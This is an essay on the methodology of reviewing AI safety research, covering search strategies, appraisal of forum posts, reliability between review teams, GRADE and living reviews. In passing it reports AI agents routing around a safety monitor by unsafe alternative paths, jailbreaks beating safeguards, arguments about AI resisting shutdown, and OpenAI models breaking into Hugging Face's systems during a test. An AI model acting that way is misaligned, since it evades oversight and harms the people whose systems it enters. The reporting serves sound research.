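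Some of the vocabulary has changed. Among the 16 articles, one from 2012 discusses how to confine an "Oracle AI" that can only answer questions, and one from 2014 discusses "machine ethics". A researcher today might file the first under "AI control" and the second under "alignment". Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh note that "mechanistic interpretability" became prominent only recently, although researchers had long done similar work under the name of explainable AI. A search for the new term would make the subject look newer than it is.

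Other search terms match too many irrelevant papers. A search for words beginning with "align" matches any abstract in which results "align with" earlier findings. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's graph of terms from the abstracts of their selected papers includes "food safety", "pharmacovigilance" and "bus system". They say they included only terms with a frequency of at least ten, which is hard to reconcile with their rule against papers specific to one application. They may have made the graph from a larger set of papers.

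A team can add synonyms to its search, but it then has more irrelevant records to read. McLean and colleagues used narrow terms and got about nine unique records for every article they kept from the databases. The Repository's team searched for common words such as "AI", "review" and "risk", and got more than 600 records for every document it kept. Broad terms were less likely to miss relevant documents, but they returned so many records that the team let software decide which ones to leave unread.

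Following references doesn't depend on shared vocabulary, because a paper on "alignment" can cite an older one on "machine ethics" even if neither uses the other's term. This may explain why it adds so much to reviews of complex subjects. It works less well when two groups of researchers do not cite each other, or when authors publish on the web without formal citations.

### Searching the grey literature

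Software engineers met the same difficulty earlier, because programmers and test engineers write blog posts and company reports more often than papers. *Guidelines for including grey literature and conducting multivocal literature reviews* (Garousi, Felderer and Mäntylä, 2017) adapts Kitchenham's procedure to cover this grey literature. A multivocal review is a systematic review that includes grey literature as well as academic papers.

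To decide whether to include grey literature, a team answers seven questions, and a single "yes" favours including it. One question is whether the formal literature lacks good evidence or agreement on how to measure outcomes. For AI safety the answer is yes, since Ulurmak and Kurban could not combine results from different benchmarks. The test is lenient, though. Garousi and colleagues concede that almost every topic in software engineering would get a "yes" to another question, whether context matters to the subject. They still advise against grey literature for mature academic subjects on which practitioners write little.

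They recommend searching informally for synonyms before the main search, and using a standard glossary where a field has one. They also suggest using general search engines and specialist websites, following links between pages, and directly asking people who might know of unpublished work.

A web search has no natural end, so a team needs a rule for when to stop. It can stop when new sources no longer add new ideas, after a fixed number of hits, or when it has extracted all the evidence. For a review of when to automate software tests, Google returned 1,330,000 hits. The reviewers read the first 100 and continued only if the last page still contained something relevant. In AI safety, a team can sometimes search more completely because much of the informal work is on a few sites. Arb Research, for example, collected every post on the Alignment Forum over a year.

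Garousi and colleagues also warn that the grey literature a team can find may not be typical of all unpublished work. Including it in a review may reduce the bias from journals preferring positive results, but a team that reads only the most popular forum posts introduces another bias.

### Judging a forum post

A team that finds a forum post must then decide how far to trust it. Garousi and colleagues provide a checklist of 20 questions for this, each worth up to one point. They suggested 10 as a possible minimum score, and the five sources they tested from their own review scored between 12 and 19.

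Consider the forum post in the jailbreak example, whose author read 100 "successful" replies and found only 30 that would help anyone do harm. Suppose the author uses a pseudonym, has written earlier posts about grading software, links to the paper in question, publishes all 100 replies with a verdict on each, and admits that the sample is small. Suppose also that a well-known researcher at an AI company has written a widely shared post arguing that the jailbreak is harmless. It cites several papers and mentions some objections, but contains no data. The two posts might score as follows:

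| Criterion (maximum points) | Post with data, pseudonymous author | Opinion post, well-known author |
|---|---|---|
| Authority of the author and publisher (4) | 1 | 3 |
| Methodology (6) | 6 | 3 |
| Objectivity (4) | 4 | 1 |
| Clear date (1) | 1 | 1 |
| Discussion of related sources (1) | 1 | 1 |
| Novelty (2) | 2 | 2 |
| Impact, such as links and comments (1) | 0 | 1 |
| Type of outlet (1) | 0 | 0 |
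| Total (20) | 15 | 12 |

The checklist ranks the posts correctly, but both would pass a minimum score of 10 because points for a famous name and a large audience can make up for missing evidence. A team in AI safety could avoid this by making some questions compulsory, for example by counting a post as evidence for a result only if its conclusions rest on data that readers can inspect. The team could still use the opinion post as a record of what an informed person thinks.

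The score for outlet also needs adjusting. Garousi and colleagues give no points to blogs, emails and tweets, and half a point to sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum arguably deserve half a point too, because they have voting and public comments. But votes measure what readers like, and a correction in the comments may be more useful to a reviewer than a high vote count.

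When a post's author uses a pseudonym, the reviewer cannot tell whether they work for a competitor of the company whose model the post criticises, so the example's full marks for objectivity are partly a guess. The reviewer can write to the author, as Garousi and colleagues recommend when a source leaves out details, or ask someone else to grade a sample of the published replies. Grading the replies is the better check because it does not depend on who the author is.

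The same result may appear as a forum post, then as a preprint, then as a conference paper, and a reviewer without a rule for duplicates could count one experiment three times. Garousi and colleagues cite a team that treated the peer-reviewed version as the main document and the informal one as a supplement.

The checklist has an item for whether a source is dated, but none for whether its author has changed it since. Forum authors can edit their posts at any time. Arb Research changed a figure in one of its posts after publication, so two reviewers who cite that post may have read different numbers. Sources can also disappear. The link to one of the five sources in Garousi and colleagues' trial had broken by the time they scored it. Reviewers can give readers a fixed text to check by recording the date they read a source, copying the passage that supports each claim and saving the page in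 a public web archive.

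## Whether fixed procedures make a review less biased

Supporters of protocols claim that readers can see what the reviewers did, that a second team would get the same result, and that the result is true. These claims are easy to confuse. The AI Risk Repository is good evidence for the first, because its team disclosed where it departed from its protocol. But two teams may apply the same written rule differently. They may also agree and both be wrong, which could happen in a review of AI safety if neither team read preprints.

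Comparing two teams' results is an indirect test for bias, meaning error that leans consistently in one direction. If the teams disagree, the procedure has not removed the reviewers' influence on the result, but teams that agree may still share a bias.

### Two maps of the same research

Wohlin, Runeson and colleagues (2013), in *On the Reliability of Mapping Studies in Software Engineering*, compared two scoping reviews, which software engineers call mapping studies. One team in Sweden and another in Brazil and the United States had each reviewed research on testing software product lines, which are families of programs that share parts, without knowing about the other's review. Wohlin, who belonged to neither team, led the comparison. Members of both teams explained their decisions to him and became co-authors.

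The Swedish team started from six papers it already knew, followed references, went through the proceedings of two conferences, and used database searches as a check. It kept 64 papers. The Brazilian-American team ran 18 search strings in five databases, looked through journals and conferences, followed references, and kept 45. Together the collections contained 76 different papers, and 33 of them (43 percent) appeared in both.

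Part of the difference came from the inclusion rules. Seven papers in the Brazilian-American collection appeared after the Swedish team's 2008 cut-off or had not been peer reviewed. Without them, the overlap rises to 33 out of 69, or 48 percent.

The rest came from differences in searching and judgment. Of the 31 papers that only the Swedish team included, the other team had never found 21 and had rejected ten after reading them. The Swedish team had missed four eligible papers in the other team's collection and rejected a fifth. Both teams had considered 44 of the papers that at least one of them accepted, and they disagreed about 11 of these, or a quarter, which a better search would not have resolved.

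The teams had also sorted their papers by type of research, using the same published scheme. In each team, two people classified every paper and resolved their disagreements by discussion. They labelled the 33 shared papers as follows:

| Type of research | Swedish team | Brazilian-American team |
|---|---|---|
| Solution tested in practice | 8 | 5 |
| New solution tested in a laboratory | 8 | 3 |
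| Solution proposed but not tested | 10 | 19 |
| Conceptual framework | 5 | 1 |
| Report of experience | 2 | 4 |
| Opinion | 0 | 1 |

The teams gave the same label to only 11 of the 33 papers, or 33 percent. If each team had assigned its labels at random in the same proportions, they would still have agreed on about 24.5 percent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement, so it is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it is (0.333 − 0.245) ÷ (1 − 0.245), or about 0.12.

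In ten of the 22 disagreements, the Swedish team thought a paper had tested a solution and the other team thought it had only proposed one. Wohlin and colleagues point out that these types overlap, because researchers may propose a solution and then test it in the same paper. But the Swedish team counted 16 of the 33 papers as testing a solution, while the other team counted only eight, so a funder deciding whether the field needed more testing could reach opposite conclusions from the two maps.

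Both teams had followed the usual advice to have two people classify each paper. This produced agreement within each team but very little between the two teams, probably because colleagues who discuss their cases come to interpret the categories the same way.

### When teams share a question

*How reliable are systematic reviews in empirical software engineering?* (MacDonell, Shepperd and colleagues, 2010) reports a more encouraging result. The four researchers split into two teams and independently reviewed how models based on other companies' data compare with models based on a company's own data for estimating the cost of software projects. The teams found largely the same papers, with an overlap that Kitchenham later put at 90 percent, and reached similar answers even though they worked in different ways.

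MacDonell and colleagues conclude that the systematic review is a robust method "in this context at least". The context was favourable because both teams knew the subject well and answered the same narrow question, whereas the two product line teams had each written their own questions. Kitchenham, who advocates the method, was also one of the four researchers. Wohlin and colleagues say that if the method had failed here, it would be hard to believe that it worked for broader subjects.

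Neither study shows how much of the agreement came from the protocol. Four specialists who know the same narrow literature might have agreed without a protocol, and two experts mapping product line testing from memory might have overlapped by less than 43 percent. To find out, researchers would have to give the same question to several teams with a protocol and several without.

Kitchenham, Brereton and Budgen came closer to comparing the two kinds of review in *Mapping study completeness and reliability*. They checked their own map of research on software testing against an earlier expert review and six other reviews of overlapping subjects. They concluded that they had missed at least 10 percent of the relevant papers, and many more in some comparisons, though the other reviews had missed papers too.

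Health researchers disagree in similar ways. Wohlin and colleagues mention a comparison of eight reviews of programmes to increase physical activity, in which most of the studies appeared in only one review. They also cite an overview of reviews that reached different conclusions about whether telemedicine works. The reviewers may have differed in how they judged costs and benefits to patients, which a search protocol does not settle.

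In 2013, two teams reviewed the same medical treatment with most of the differences in searching removed. The treatment was rhBMP-2, a protein that surgeons use to make vertebrae grow together. Medtronic, the manufacturer, gave Yale University the individual patient data from its trials, and Yale commissioned separate reviews from the University of York and Oregon Health & Science University. The York team analysed 12 randomised trials and the Oregon team 13, most of them the same Medtronic trials.

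Both teams concluded that rhBMP-2 offered patients no important advantage over a bone graft, the standard treatment, but their findings on fusion and cancer differed. The York team found that vertebrae fused more often with rhBMP-2, while the Oregon team found similar rates of fusion. The York team called the evidence on cancer inconclusive. The Oregon team reported a higher risk after two years but warned that few patients had developed cancer.

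The Oregon team also found that early journal articles had misrepresented the product's benefits and harms. Two teams with excellent protocols but only those articles to review might have reached the same wrong conclusion. Reviewers of AI safety run the same risk whenever a company decides which of its own test results to release.

### Counting papers and weighing evidence

Reviewers who map a field usually report counts. A count looks objective, and anyone with the same list and categories can check it, but it is a poor way to decide whether a claim is true.

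Suppose a form of safety training reduces jailbreaks, but the studies testing it are so small that each has only a 40 percent chance of detecting the effect. A reviewer who finds ten such studies should expect about four to report a benefit and six to report none. If the reviewer sides with the majority, a practice known as vote counting, the chance of correctly concluding that the training works is about 17 percent. With 50 studies, it falls to about 6 percent. Adding studies makes the vote less reliable here, whereas it would make a meta-analysis more precise.

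The Repository's percentages are even weaker evidence of whether a claim is true, because its team counted risks that other people had listed. About 7 percent of those risks concern AI systems that pursue their own goals in conflict with human goals. Fewer than 1 percent concern AI welfare, the possibility that people will mistreat AI systems that have interests of their own. Authors may have rarely listed AI welfare because they thought it unlikely, considered it a question for philosophers, or had not thought of it. The gap between the two figures therefore does not measure how likely or severe either risk is.

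Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied how far research on AI ethics and research on AI safety deal with the same problems, because the two communities disagree about which risks deserve attention and money. They counted more papers than in their earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone*. For ethics, they used all 1,770 papers in the proceedings of the field's two main conferences since 2018. They knew of no peer-reviewed conference devoted to AI safety, so they took the 383 papers from their earlier review and added 1,397 by researchers at 35 laboratories and by other individuals, for a total of 1,780. They stopped collecting on 9 July 2025 and left out blog posts, which usually lack the metadata they needed.

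The two researchers first used software to group papers with similar wording in their titles and abstracts. From these groups they drew up a list of 60 specific risks for ethics and 56 for safety, revising their categories over three rounds. One researcher then read all 3,550 titles and abstracts twice, assigning each paper up to three categories, first from the paper's own field and then from both fields. The papers appeared in random order, and the order of the categories changed each time.

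The ethics papers dealt most often with discrimination, exclusion and toxic language, and the safety papers with faulty design choices and faulty tests. Some risks appeared almost entirely in one field, such as people's inability to appeal automated decisions (ethics) and self-improving AI systems (safety). Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also identified seven concerns shared by both fields, including unexplained model behaviour, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use.

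The two fields often approach a shared concern differently. Ethics researchers want explanations that people can use when a system has made a decision about them, while safety researchers want to understand a model's inner workings so they can monitor and control it. The language of the two fields has become more similar, mostly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may be part of the reason, since they make scientific prose more uniform.

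The finding that the two fields share several concerns is fairly secure, because it requires only a moderate number of papers on each concern. The relative size of the categories is less certain, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accepted everything the two ethics conferences had published but rejected safety papers about a single application. A paper on bias in hiring software could therefore count as ethics research, while a paper on safe control of a power grid would not count as safety research.

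The random order kept tiredness, or a category's place on the list, from favouring one type of risk. It could not correct for a coder who consistently interpreted one category too broadly, and with only one coder, no disagreement could reveal the problem. The choice of papers also mattered. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, the largest category was noisy and unusual data, but faulty design and testing became the largest once the laboratory papers were included. The coding method had also changed, so the new papers may not account for the whole shift.

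### GRADE and its fit with AI research

In medicine, many reviewers judge the quality of evidence using GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). They rate all the evidence for a claim together, as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies, in which researchers do not assign the treatment, starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating if the studies have design flaws, contradict one another, give imprecise results, or involve patients or treatments different from those under review. They also lower it if unfavourable studies probably went unpublished. They can raise the rating of observational evidence, for example when the effect is very large.

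GRADE fits experiments on AI models poorly. Doctors randomise patients to make the treated and untreated groups alike. An AI researcher can often give identical prompts to two copies of a model, one with safety training and one without, so randomisation isn't needed for this purpose. A reviewer who applied GRADE literally might still mark the experiment down for not being randomised.

A very narrow confidence interval can make a result look more reliable than it is. A researcher can get one by running 100,000 prompts, but it applies only to that model and that type of prompt. The more serious doubts are whether the prompts resemble real attacks, whether the grading software was right, whether the model had seen the test during training, and whether the result would hold for a newer model. A reviewer could lower the rating of almost any AI experiment for these reasons, and the ratings would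 then do little to distinguish good experiments from bad ones.

Conceptual arguments, such as the one about AI systems resisting shutdown, fit even less well because they contain no measured effect. A reviewer could rate them very low for lack of trials, but this would not help a reader decide whether the arguments' premises are true.

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) tried GRADE on research of this kind in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*. LLM agents are systems in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as calling software tools. The review covers 38 studies of how to write precise safety rules for agents, check their plans against the rules, and stop them when they break a rule.

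Most of the 38 papers describe software or survey other work, so Dantas and colleagues could not use Cochrane's tool for assessing bias in randomised trials. They instead assessed whether each study tested safety properties that matched real risks, had adequate controls and went beyond toy problems, and whether its authors disclosed failures. They judged six studies to have a low risk of bias, 14 a moderate risk and 12 a high risk. They did not rate the other six because those studies made no testable claim.

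They then applied GRADE to the field's nine main claims. They rated the evidence for two as moderate and for seven as very low, and each of those seven depended on one or two studies in a narrow area. Dantas and colleagues consider one study's finding the most consequential in their collection. In that study, monitoring software blocked 94 percent of the agents' unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Readers should know that a figure like this comes from a single study, and a grade is a quick way to tell them.

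Seven of the nine claims have the same grade, which makes the grades less useful for comparing them. Dantas and colleagues also attribute the field's low certainty partly to the absence of randomised evaluations. That may be too harsh on experiments in which researchers ran the same tasks with and without a safeguard.

### What a repeated search revealed

One person screened all the records for this review in May 2026. In September, Dantas and colleagues ran the same eight search strings in the same six databases, and three of them independently screened the 37 records they found. All three agreed on 32. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among more than two people, was 0.81, which is high.

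That figure describes only the screening. The September search returned just 13 of the 38 studies in the review. All three screeners, including the person who had accepted all 13 in May, accepted ten of these and rejected the other three. Dantas and colleagues kept the three rejected studies because one of their categories depended on them.

All three screeners also accepted ten papers that had existed in May but were missing from the original collection. The review had therefore included only half of the 20 older papers that all three accepted in September. One likely reason the results were unstable is that the team had searched most of the databases through a general web search, whose results can change from month to month.

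In three of the five disputed cases, the original screener wanted to include a paper that both colleagues rejected. Dantas and colleagues attribute this to their rule of keeping a paper when in doubt. A single screener who leans towards inclusion will do so throughout, and readers would not have known about this tendency without the second check.

Dantas and colleagues deserve credit for publishing results that count against their own review. But they did not keep the individual screening records from May, so nobody can rescreen the original set. They acknowledge that the September check measures the consistency of screening, not whether the original search can be reproduced.

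### Other ways to appraise AI research

Ulurmak and Kurban call *EvalSafetyGap* a "systematic narrative review" because they searched by a stated procedure but found the results too varied to pool. Instead of giving formal grades, they labelled their confidence in each study as high, moderate or low, and they describe these labels as aids to comparison. A high label usually meant that the study was peer-reviewed or reported its methods in enough detail. They used studies with a low label only as background.

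The reviewers also rejected vote counting. Instead, they checked whether several studies had found the same problem under comparable conditions, and which details of the tests might explain conflicting results. For an attack on a model, they recorded the model, the grader, the attacker's access and the number of attempts. If a paper left these out, they drew a narrower conclusion that didn't rely on its numbers.

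Ulurmak and Kurban could accept one claim in a paper and doubt another. For example, a study may be strong evidence that a safeguard worked on the model tested, but weak evidence that it would work on other models. This suits AI research better than a single grade for each paper would. However, another team might not assign the same labels, because it would have to decide how much detail is enough. Ulurmak and Kurban leave independent screening by a second person to future updates.

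In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined the field's research habits. He argues that safety researchers need stricter standards than other AI researchers because they have to show that a system will not do something, even under attack. He registered a plan to have two people code each of at least 30 papers for five features. So far he has reported a pilot of ten papers, which he coded alone.

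Nine of the ten papers discussed remaining risks or uncertainty, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited independent verification of its central claim, such as a replication, an outside audit or a test by an external team (95 percent confidence interval, 0 to 27.8 percent). Navaie concludes that independent verification cannot be common in alignment research.

The pilot is too weak to support that conclusion. The interval accounts for chance in which ten papers Navaie drew, but not for mistakes by the coder, who was also proposing a code of practice that requires independent verification. The definition also pushes the count towards zero. Other researchers normally try to replicate a result only after it is published, so a paper can rarely cite a replication of its own main result. A second coder using the same definition might agree on all ten papers and repeat the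 same error. Navaie presents the pilot as indicative and says the full study is in progress. The full study's coders could correct this error by also searching for later papers that tested each claim.

### Ioannidis's charge

Medicine has more experience than AI safety with routine systematic reviews. In *The Mass Production of Redundant, Misleading, and Conflicted Systematic Reviews and Meta-analyses* (2016), the epidemiologist John Ioannidis argued that many of them did little for patients. Of the 185 meta-analyses of antidepressants for depression published between 2007 and 2014, many had authors who worked for drug companies or had ties to them, and their conclusions tended to suit the sponsors. Other reviewers had pooled unreliable genetic studies and produced precise but misleading results. By his rough estimate, only 3 percent of meta-analyses were both sound and useful to clinicians.

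The criticism about sponsors most weakens the claim that fixed procedures reduce bias. A company can choose a comparison, outcome and time period that favour the answer it wants, write them into a protocol, and follow it faithfully. Readers may be able to see each choice, but few will know the subject well enough to recognise which ones produced the answer.

Defenders of systematic reviews reply that badly done reviews don't show the method is bad. A redundant review wastes effort without being wrong, and a misleading one usually breaks rules that good reviewers follow, such as not pooling studies that measure different things. This defence is reasonable, and the comparison by MacDonell and colleagues shows that skilled teams with a clear question can agree. But the same defence applies to narrative reviews, since the careless ones that Mulrow counted don't show how good a careful expert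 review can be. A fair comparison would check careful reviews of both kinds against an answer that became known later. Antman and colleagues came closest to this with heart attack treatments, which large trials eventually settled, but few questions in AI safety have been settled that firmly.

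## How quickly reviews go out of date

A review describes the research as it stood when the reviewers stopped collecting it. Months pass before they publish, and people keep using the review as new work appears. Medical researchers have measured both periods, and their figures are a useful baseline for AI safety, although treatments change much more slowly than AI models.

### How long medical reviews take and last

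*Analysis of the time and workers needed to conduct systematic reviews* (Borah, Brown and colleagues, 2017) covers 195 published reviews from PROSPERO, a public register of plans for health reviews. The average time from registered start to publication was 67 weeks, with a range of 6 to 186 weeks. Some reviews probably took longer than recorded, because teams often do preparatory work before the start date they register.

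Much of this time is spent waiting. Borah and colleagues cite an earlier study in which specialists at a private company needed a median of 1,110 hours per review, or about 28 weeks for one person working full time. Academics usually fit a review around other duties. *A full systematic review was completed in 2 weeks using automation tools* (Clark, Glasziou and colleagues, 2020) describes a much faster review, so 67 weeks reflects how medical teams usually work rather than a minimum set by the method. Teams also tend to underestimate how long a review will take. In *How long does it take to complete and publish a systematic review*, which covers reviews of animal studies, review teams expected to need a median of 6.8 months but took 11.5 to submit to a journal and 16.2 to publish.

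The best-known figures on how quickly reviews go out of date after publication come from Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007), in *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* They followed 100 reviews of drugs, devices and procedures, looking for new evidence important enough to require an update. Evidence counted if it changed whether a result was statistically significant, changed the size of a main effect by at least 50 percent, or added new information about harm. Such evidence had appeared within 5.5 years for half the reviews, within two years for 23 percent, and by the day of publication for 7 percent.

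Slow publication shortened the time each review stayed current after it appeared. Four percent of the reviews had a signal that they were out of date within a year of the end of their search, but 15 percent had one within a year of publication. Reviews whose studies disagreed with one another went out of date about twice as fast as the rest. This is a bad sign for AI safety, where results often conflict.

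A signal does not mean the review was wrong. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results* cites studies in which only 3 to 9 percent of updated Cochrane reviews changed their results or conclusions. This may be why many medical teams don't hurry. According to *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)*, 63 percent of 8,141 Cochrane reviews of treatments had never been updated. In *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence*, teams took a median of 25 months to update even the 15 reviews for which new trials had appeared within a year.

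### Delays in AI safety reviews

Four of the AI safety reviews already discussed give a clear end date for their search or the period they cover. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (2026) was announced on 3 February 2026. Arb Research posted its Shallow Review in December 2025, at most 31 days after its end date.

| Review | End of search or evidence | First published | Delay |
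|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Safety for Everyone* | 1 November 2023 | 13 February 2025 | 470 days |
| AI Risk Repository | 4 April 2024 | 14 August 2024 | 132 days |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | 30 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 65 days |
| Shallow Review 2025 | 30 November 2025 | December 2025 | 31 days at most |

The two reviews with formal searches were the slowest, but the Repository was only 67 days slower than the International AI Safety Report, while *AI Safety for Everyone* was 338 days slower than the Repository. The Repository's team had about six times as many records as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh had for *AI Safety for Everyone*, but it assessed only 91 documents in full, while they read 383. The amount of reading per person probably explains more of the difference in speed than having a protocol does.

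The delays also cover different stages of the work. A systematic team usually searches early, then spends months screening, reading and coding. Experts can write for most of a year and keep adding evidence until shortly before they publish. Bengio and colleagues began planning the 2026 edition in February 2025, so the whole project took about a year, which is not much less than the average medical review. A systematic team could also include recent evidence by repeating its search just before publication and screening only the new records.

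Journals add a further delay that the table mostly leaves out, because it uses the date each review first appeared. The Repository's journal article came out in March 2026, nearly two years after the original search, and by then the team had released three newer versions of the database. Journals can be faster. *Study-based registers reduce waste in systematic reviewing* reports that the median time from search to publication in medicine was 14 months in 2008 and 8 months in 2013.

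The table contains little information about team size or funding. The International AI Safety Report has a large writing team and a secretariat, which speeds up drafting, but the team also has far more reviewers to answer. The Shallow Review was quick partly because each entry received only about two hours of work. In medicine, Borah and colleagues report that funded reviews took longer than others, with averages of 42 and 26 weeks. Those figures can't be right as printed, because the average for all reviews, 67 weeks, would have to lie between them. The four reviews in the table differ in method, depth, staff and funding, so comparing them cannot show which of these caused a delay. The Repository does show that a team can run a formal search and publish within five months.

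### A finding that aged in three months

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could "reliably complete" some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. The figure comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do without human help, and "reliably" here means four times out of five.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the measure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take, though for some tasks it estimates the time instead. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 80 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts an 80 percent chance of success. It measures difficulty,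 not the agent's working time, which is usually much shorter than a person's. The 50 percent horizon is longer because it is based on a lower success rate. For the best systems, Bengio and colleagues give just over two hours at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the longest 80 percent time horizon METR had recorded as of 20 April 2026 was 1.5 hours. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which raised the figure to 3 hours 6 minutes, about six times the half hour that Bengio and colleagues had reported three months earlier.

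Part of this increase came from a change in METR's test rather than from better models. On 29 January, five days before the report came out, METR (2026) replaced its set of 170 tasks with one of 228 and raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. When it retested some older models, the 50 percent horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, or 55 percent. Claude Opus 4.5's rose by 11 percent, and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell.

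METR published this comparison only for the 50 percent horizon, so it doesn't show how far the 80 percent horizon moved. If that also rose by 55 percent, the half hour would become about 47 minutes on the new tasks, and 3 hours 6 minutes would still be about four times as long. METR also corrected a calculation error in March. The new tasks alone are unlikely to explain such a large rise, but the factor of six compares results from two different tests.

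The report's 50 percent figure, "just over two hours", was already out of date when it was published. METR added estimates for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November 2025, within the report's evidence period, and for Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December. Its best estimates on the old tasks were 173 and 289 minutes. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 was very wide, from under two hours to about 21 hours.

Forecasts went out of date just as fast. Between 20 April and 11 May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts to predict the longest 80 percent horizon at the end of 2026, and their median answer was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR's new measurement was already within 20 minutes of that figure.

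If a quantity doubles every *D* days, a figure that is *t* days old is too low by a factor of 2^(t/D). METR puts the doubling time of the 50 percent horizon at 196 days for the whole period since 2019, but at 89 days since 2024, and says that the 80 percent horizon follows a very similar trend. A delay of 65 days, as for the International AI Safety Report, would make a reported horizon too low by a factor of about 1.3 at the slower rate and 1.7 at the faster one. With a delay of 470 days, as for *AI Safety for Everyone*, the factors would be about 5 and 39. That paper classifies research topics, so the delay affected its findings much less.

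Tests also go out of date. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the enlarged set of tasks as "nearly saturated", and METR now warns that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Even a reviewer who updated the horizon estimate every month would eventually have no reliable figure to report.

### What ages quickly and what lasts

Statements that AI systems cannot yet do something can go out of date at least as easily as measurements, because a single event can overturn them. In their executive summary, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, published a report about the incident in September. Bengio said that the three conditions for loss of control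 had come together in a real system over the summer, according to the Hindustan Times article *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*.

The February and September reports define loss of control differently, so they do not flatly contradict each other. In the February report, the term meant that AI systems were operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The UN panel applies it when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The break-in eventually ended, so it might meet the panel's definition but not the earlier one. Readers comparing the two reports need to account for changes in both the evidence and the wording.

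Arguments usually go out of date more slowly than test results. The argument about AI systems resisting shutdown, for example, does not depend on the newest model's scores. New experiments may make a premise more or less plausible, but a careful account of the argument from several years ago is still useful. So is Bengio and colleagues' description of the dilemma facing policymakers, who may choose ineffective rules if they act early and leave people unprotected if they wait for proof.

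Categories go out of date at an intermediate rate. The Repository has kept its seven domains while more than doubling in size, although this is partly because the team sorts new risks into existing domains. Arb Research reorganised its whole review between 2024 and 2025. Broad types of harm seem to change more slowly than the research programmes aimed at preventing them.

These differences matter more to the choice of method than how long reviews stay current on average. A systematic review that takes a year is a reasonable way to classify risks or compare arguments. For capability levels, reviewers would do better to name the model, the test version and the date, and refer readers to a regularly updated source.

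### How a living review works

A living review is meant to be both careful and current. If the team that reviewed safety training against jailbreaks decided to keep its review up to date, it would add to its protocol how often it will search for new studies, what kind of new result would change its conclusions, and when it will stop updating the review.

Each month the team runs the same search terms in the same three databases, limited to records added since the last search. Two people screen those records by the original criteria, then extract, code and appraise any eligible studies as before. If there are any, the team repeats the analysis and releases a new numbered version. Otherwise it changes only the date of the last search, so readers know that the conclusions are still current. The team keeps old versions online because other people may have cited them.

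For example, the two studies pooled earlier gave an average cut of 12 percentage points in the success rate of jailbreaks. A new study finds a cut of only 2 points, with a standard error of 2. The pooled estimate becomes (10 × 1/4 + 20 × 1/16 + 2 × 1/4) ÷ (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/4), or about 7.6 points. This 37 percent fall would not count as a signal under the 50 percent rule that Shojania and colleagues used.

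But in AI safety, the new study probably tested a newer model. If the training has stopped working on current models, the 7.6-point figure is accurate for neither the old models nor the new ones. A living review of AI research therefore needs a rule for dropping old results, or at least for reporting each generation of models separately.

Repeated analysis also increases the risk of a false positive. If a technique has no effect and a team tests the accumulated data at the usual 5 percent level after each of ten equal batches, the chance of at least one statistically significant result is about 19 percent. Teams can correct for this with a stricter threshold, which they should choose before the first update.

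The greatest burden of keeping a review up to date is the labour. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* reports that repeating a search on animal models of nerve pain after three years found 11,000 new publications to screen, or about 300 a month. Searching monthly spreads this work out without reducing it, and somebody has to keep doing it after the team has received credit for the first publication. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, the protocol of a living review, likewise says that reviewers have to commit to their reviews as well as publish them. The effort makes most sense when decisions depend on the answer and new studies are likely to change it.

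### The key updates to the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report's writers chose a less demanding solution, supplementing the annual report with two shorter ones. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl argued in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (October 2025) that the field moved too fast for a single annual report. The first shorter report came out on 15 October 2025 (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *First key update*, 2025) and the second on 25 November (*Second key update*, 2025). Bengio called the first update a bridge to the next full edition in the International AI Safety Report's announcement.

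The first update covered capabilities and the risks they create, and *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered safeguards and risk management. It reported, for example, that attackers given ten attempts could still get past a model's safeguards about half the time, and that at least 12 companies had published safety frameworks, more than twice as many as before. Both figures will go out of date quickly, but the update's explanation of why developers should use several layers of safeguards, so that one can catch what another misses, should last much longer.

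These updates are not a living review, because the writers used their judgment to pick subjects and gather evidence, as they do for the full report, and published separate documents instead of revising the January text. A reader who opened the 2025 edition in December would have had to know that the updates existed and work out which earlier statements they replaced.

The updates also came at uneven intervals. The first took almost nine months, the second followed six weeks later, and a new edition came out ten weeks after that. When the Australian department revised its page in June 2026, the page still listed only the two updates from 2025. By then METR's 80 percent time horizon had passed three hours, and the February edition's figure of half an hour had no official correction.

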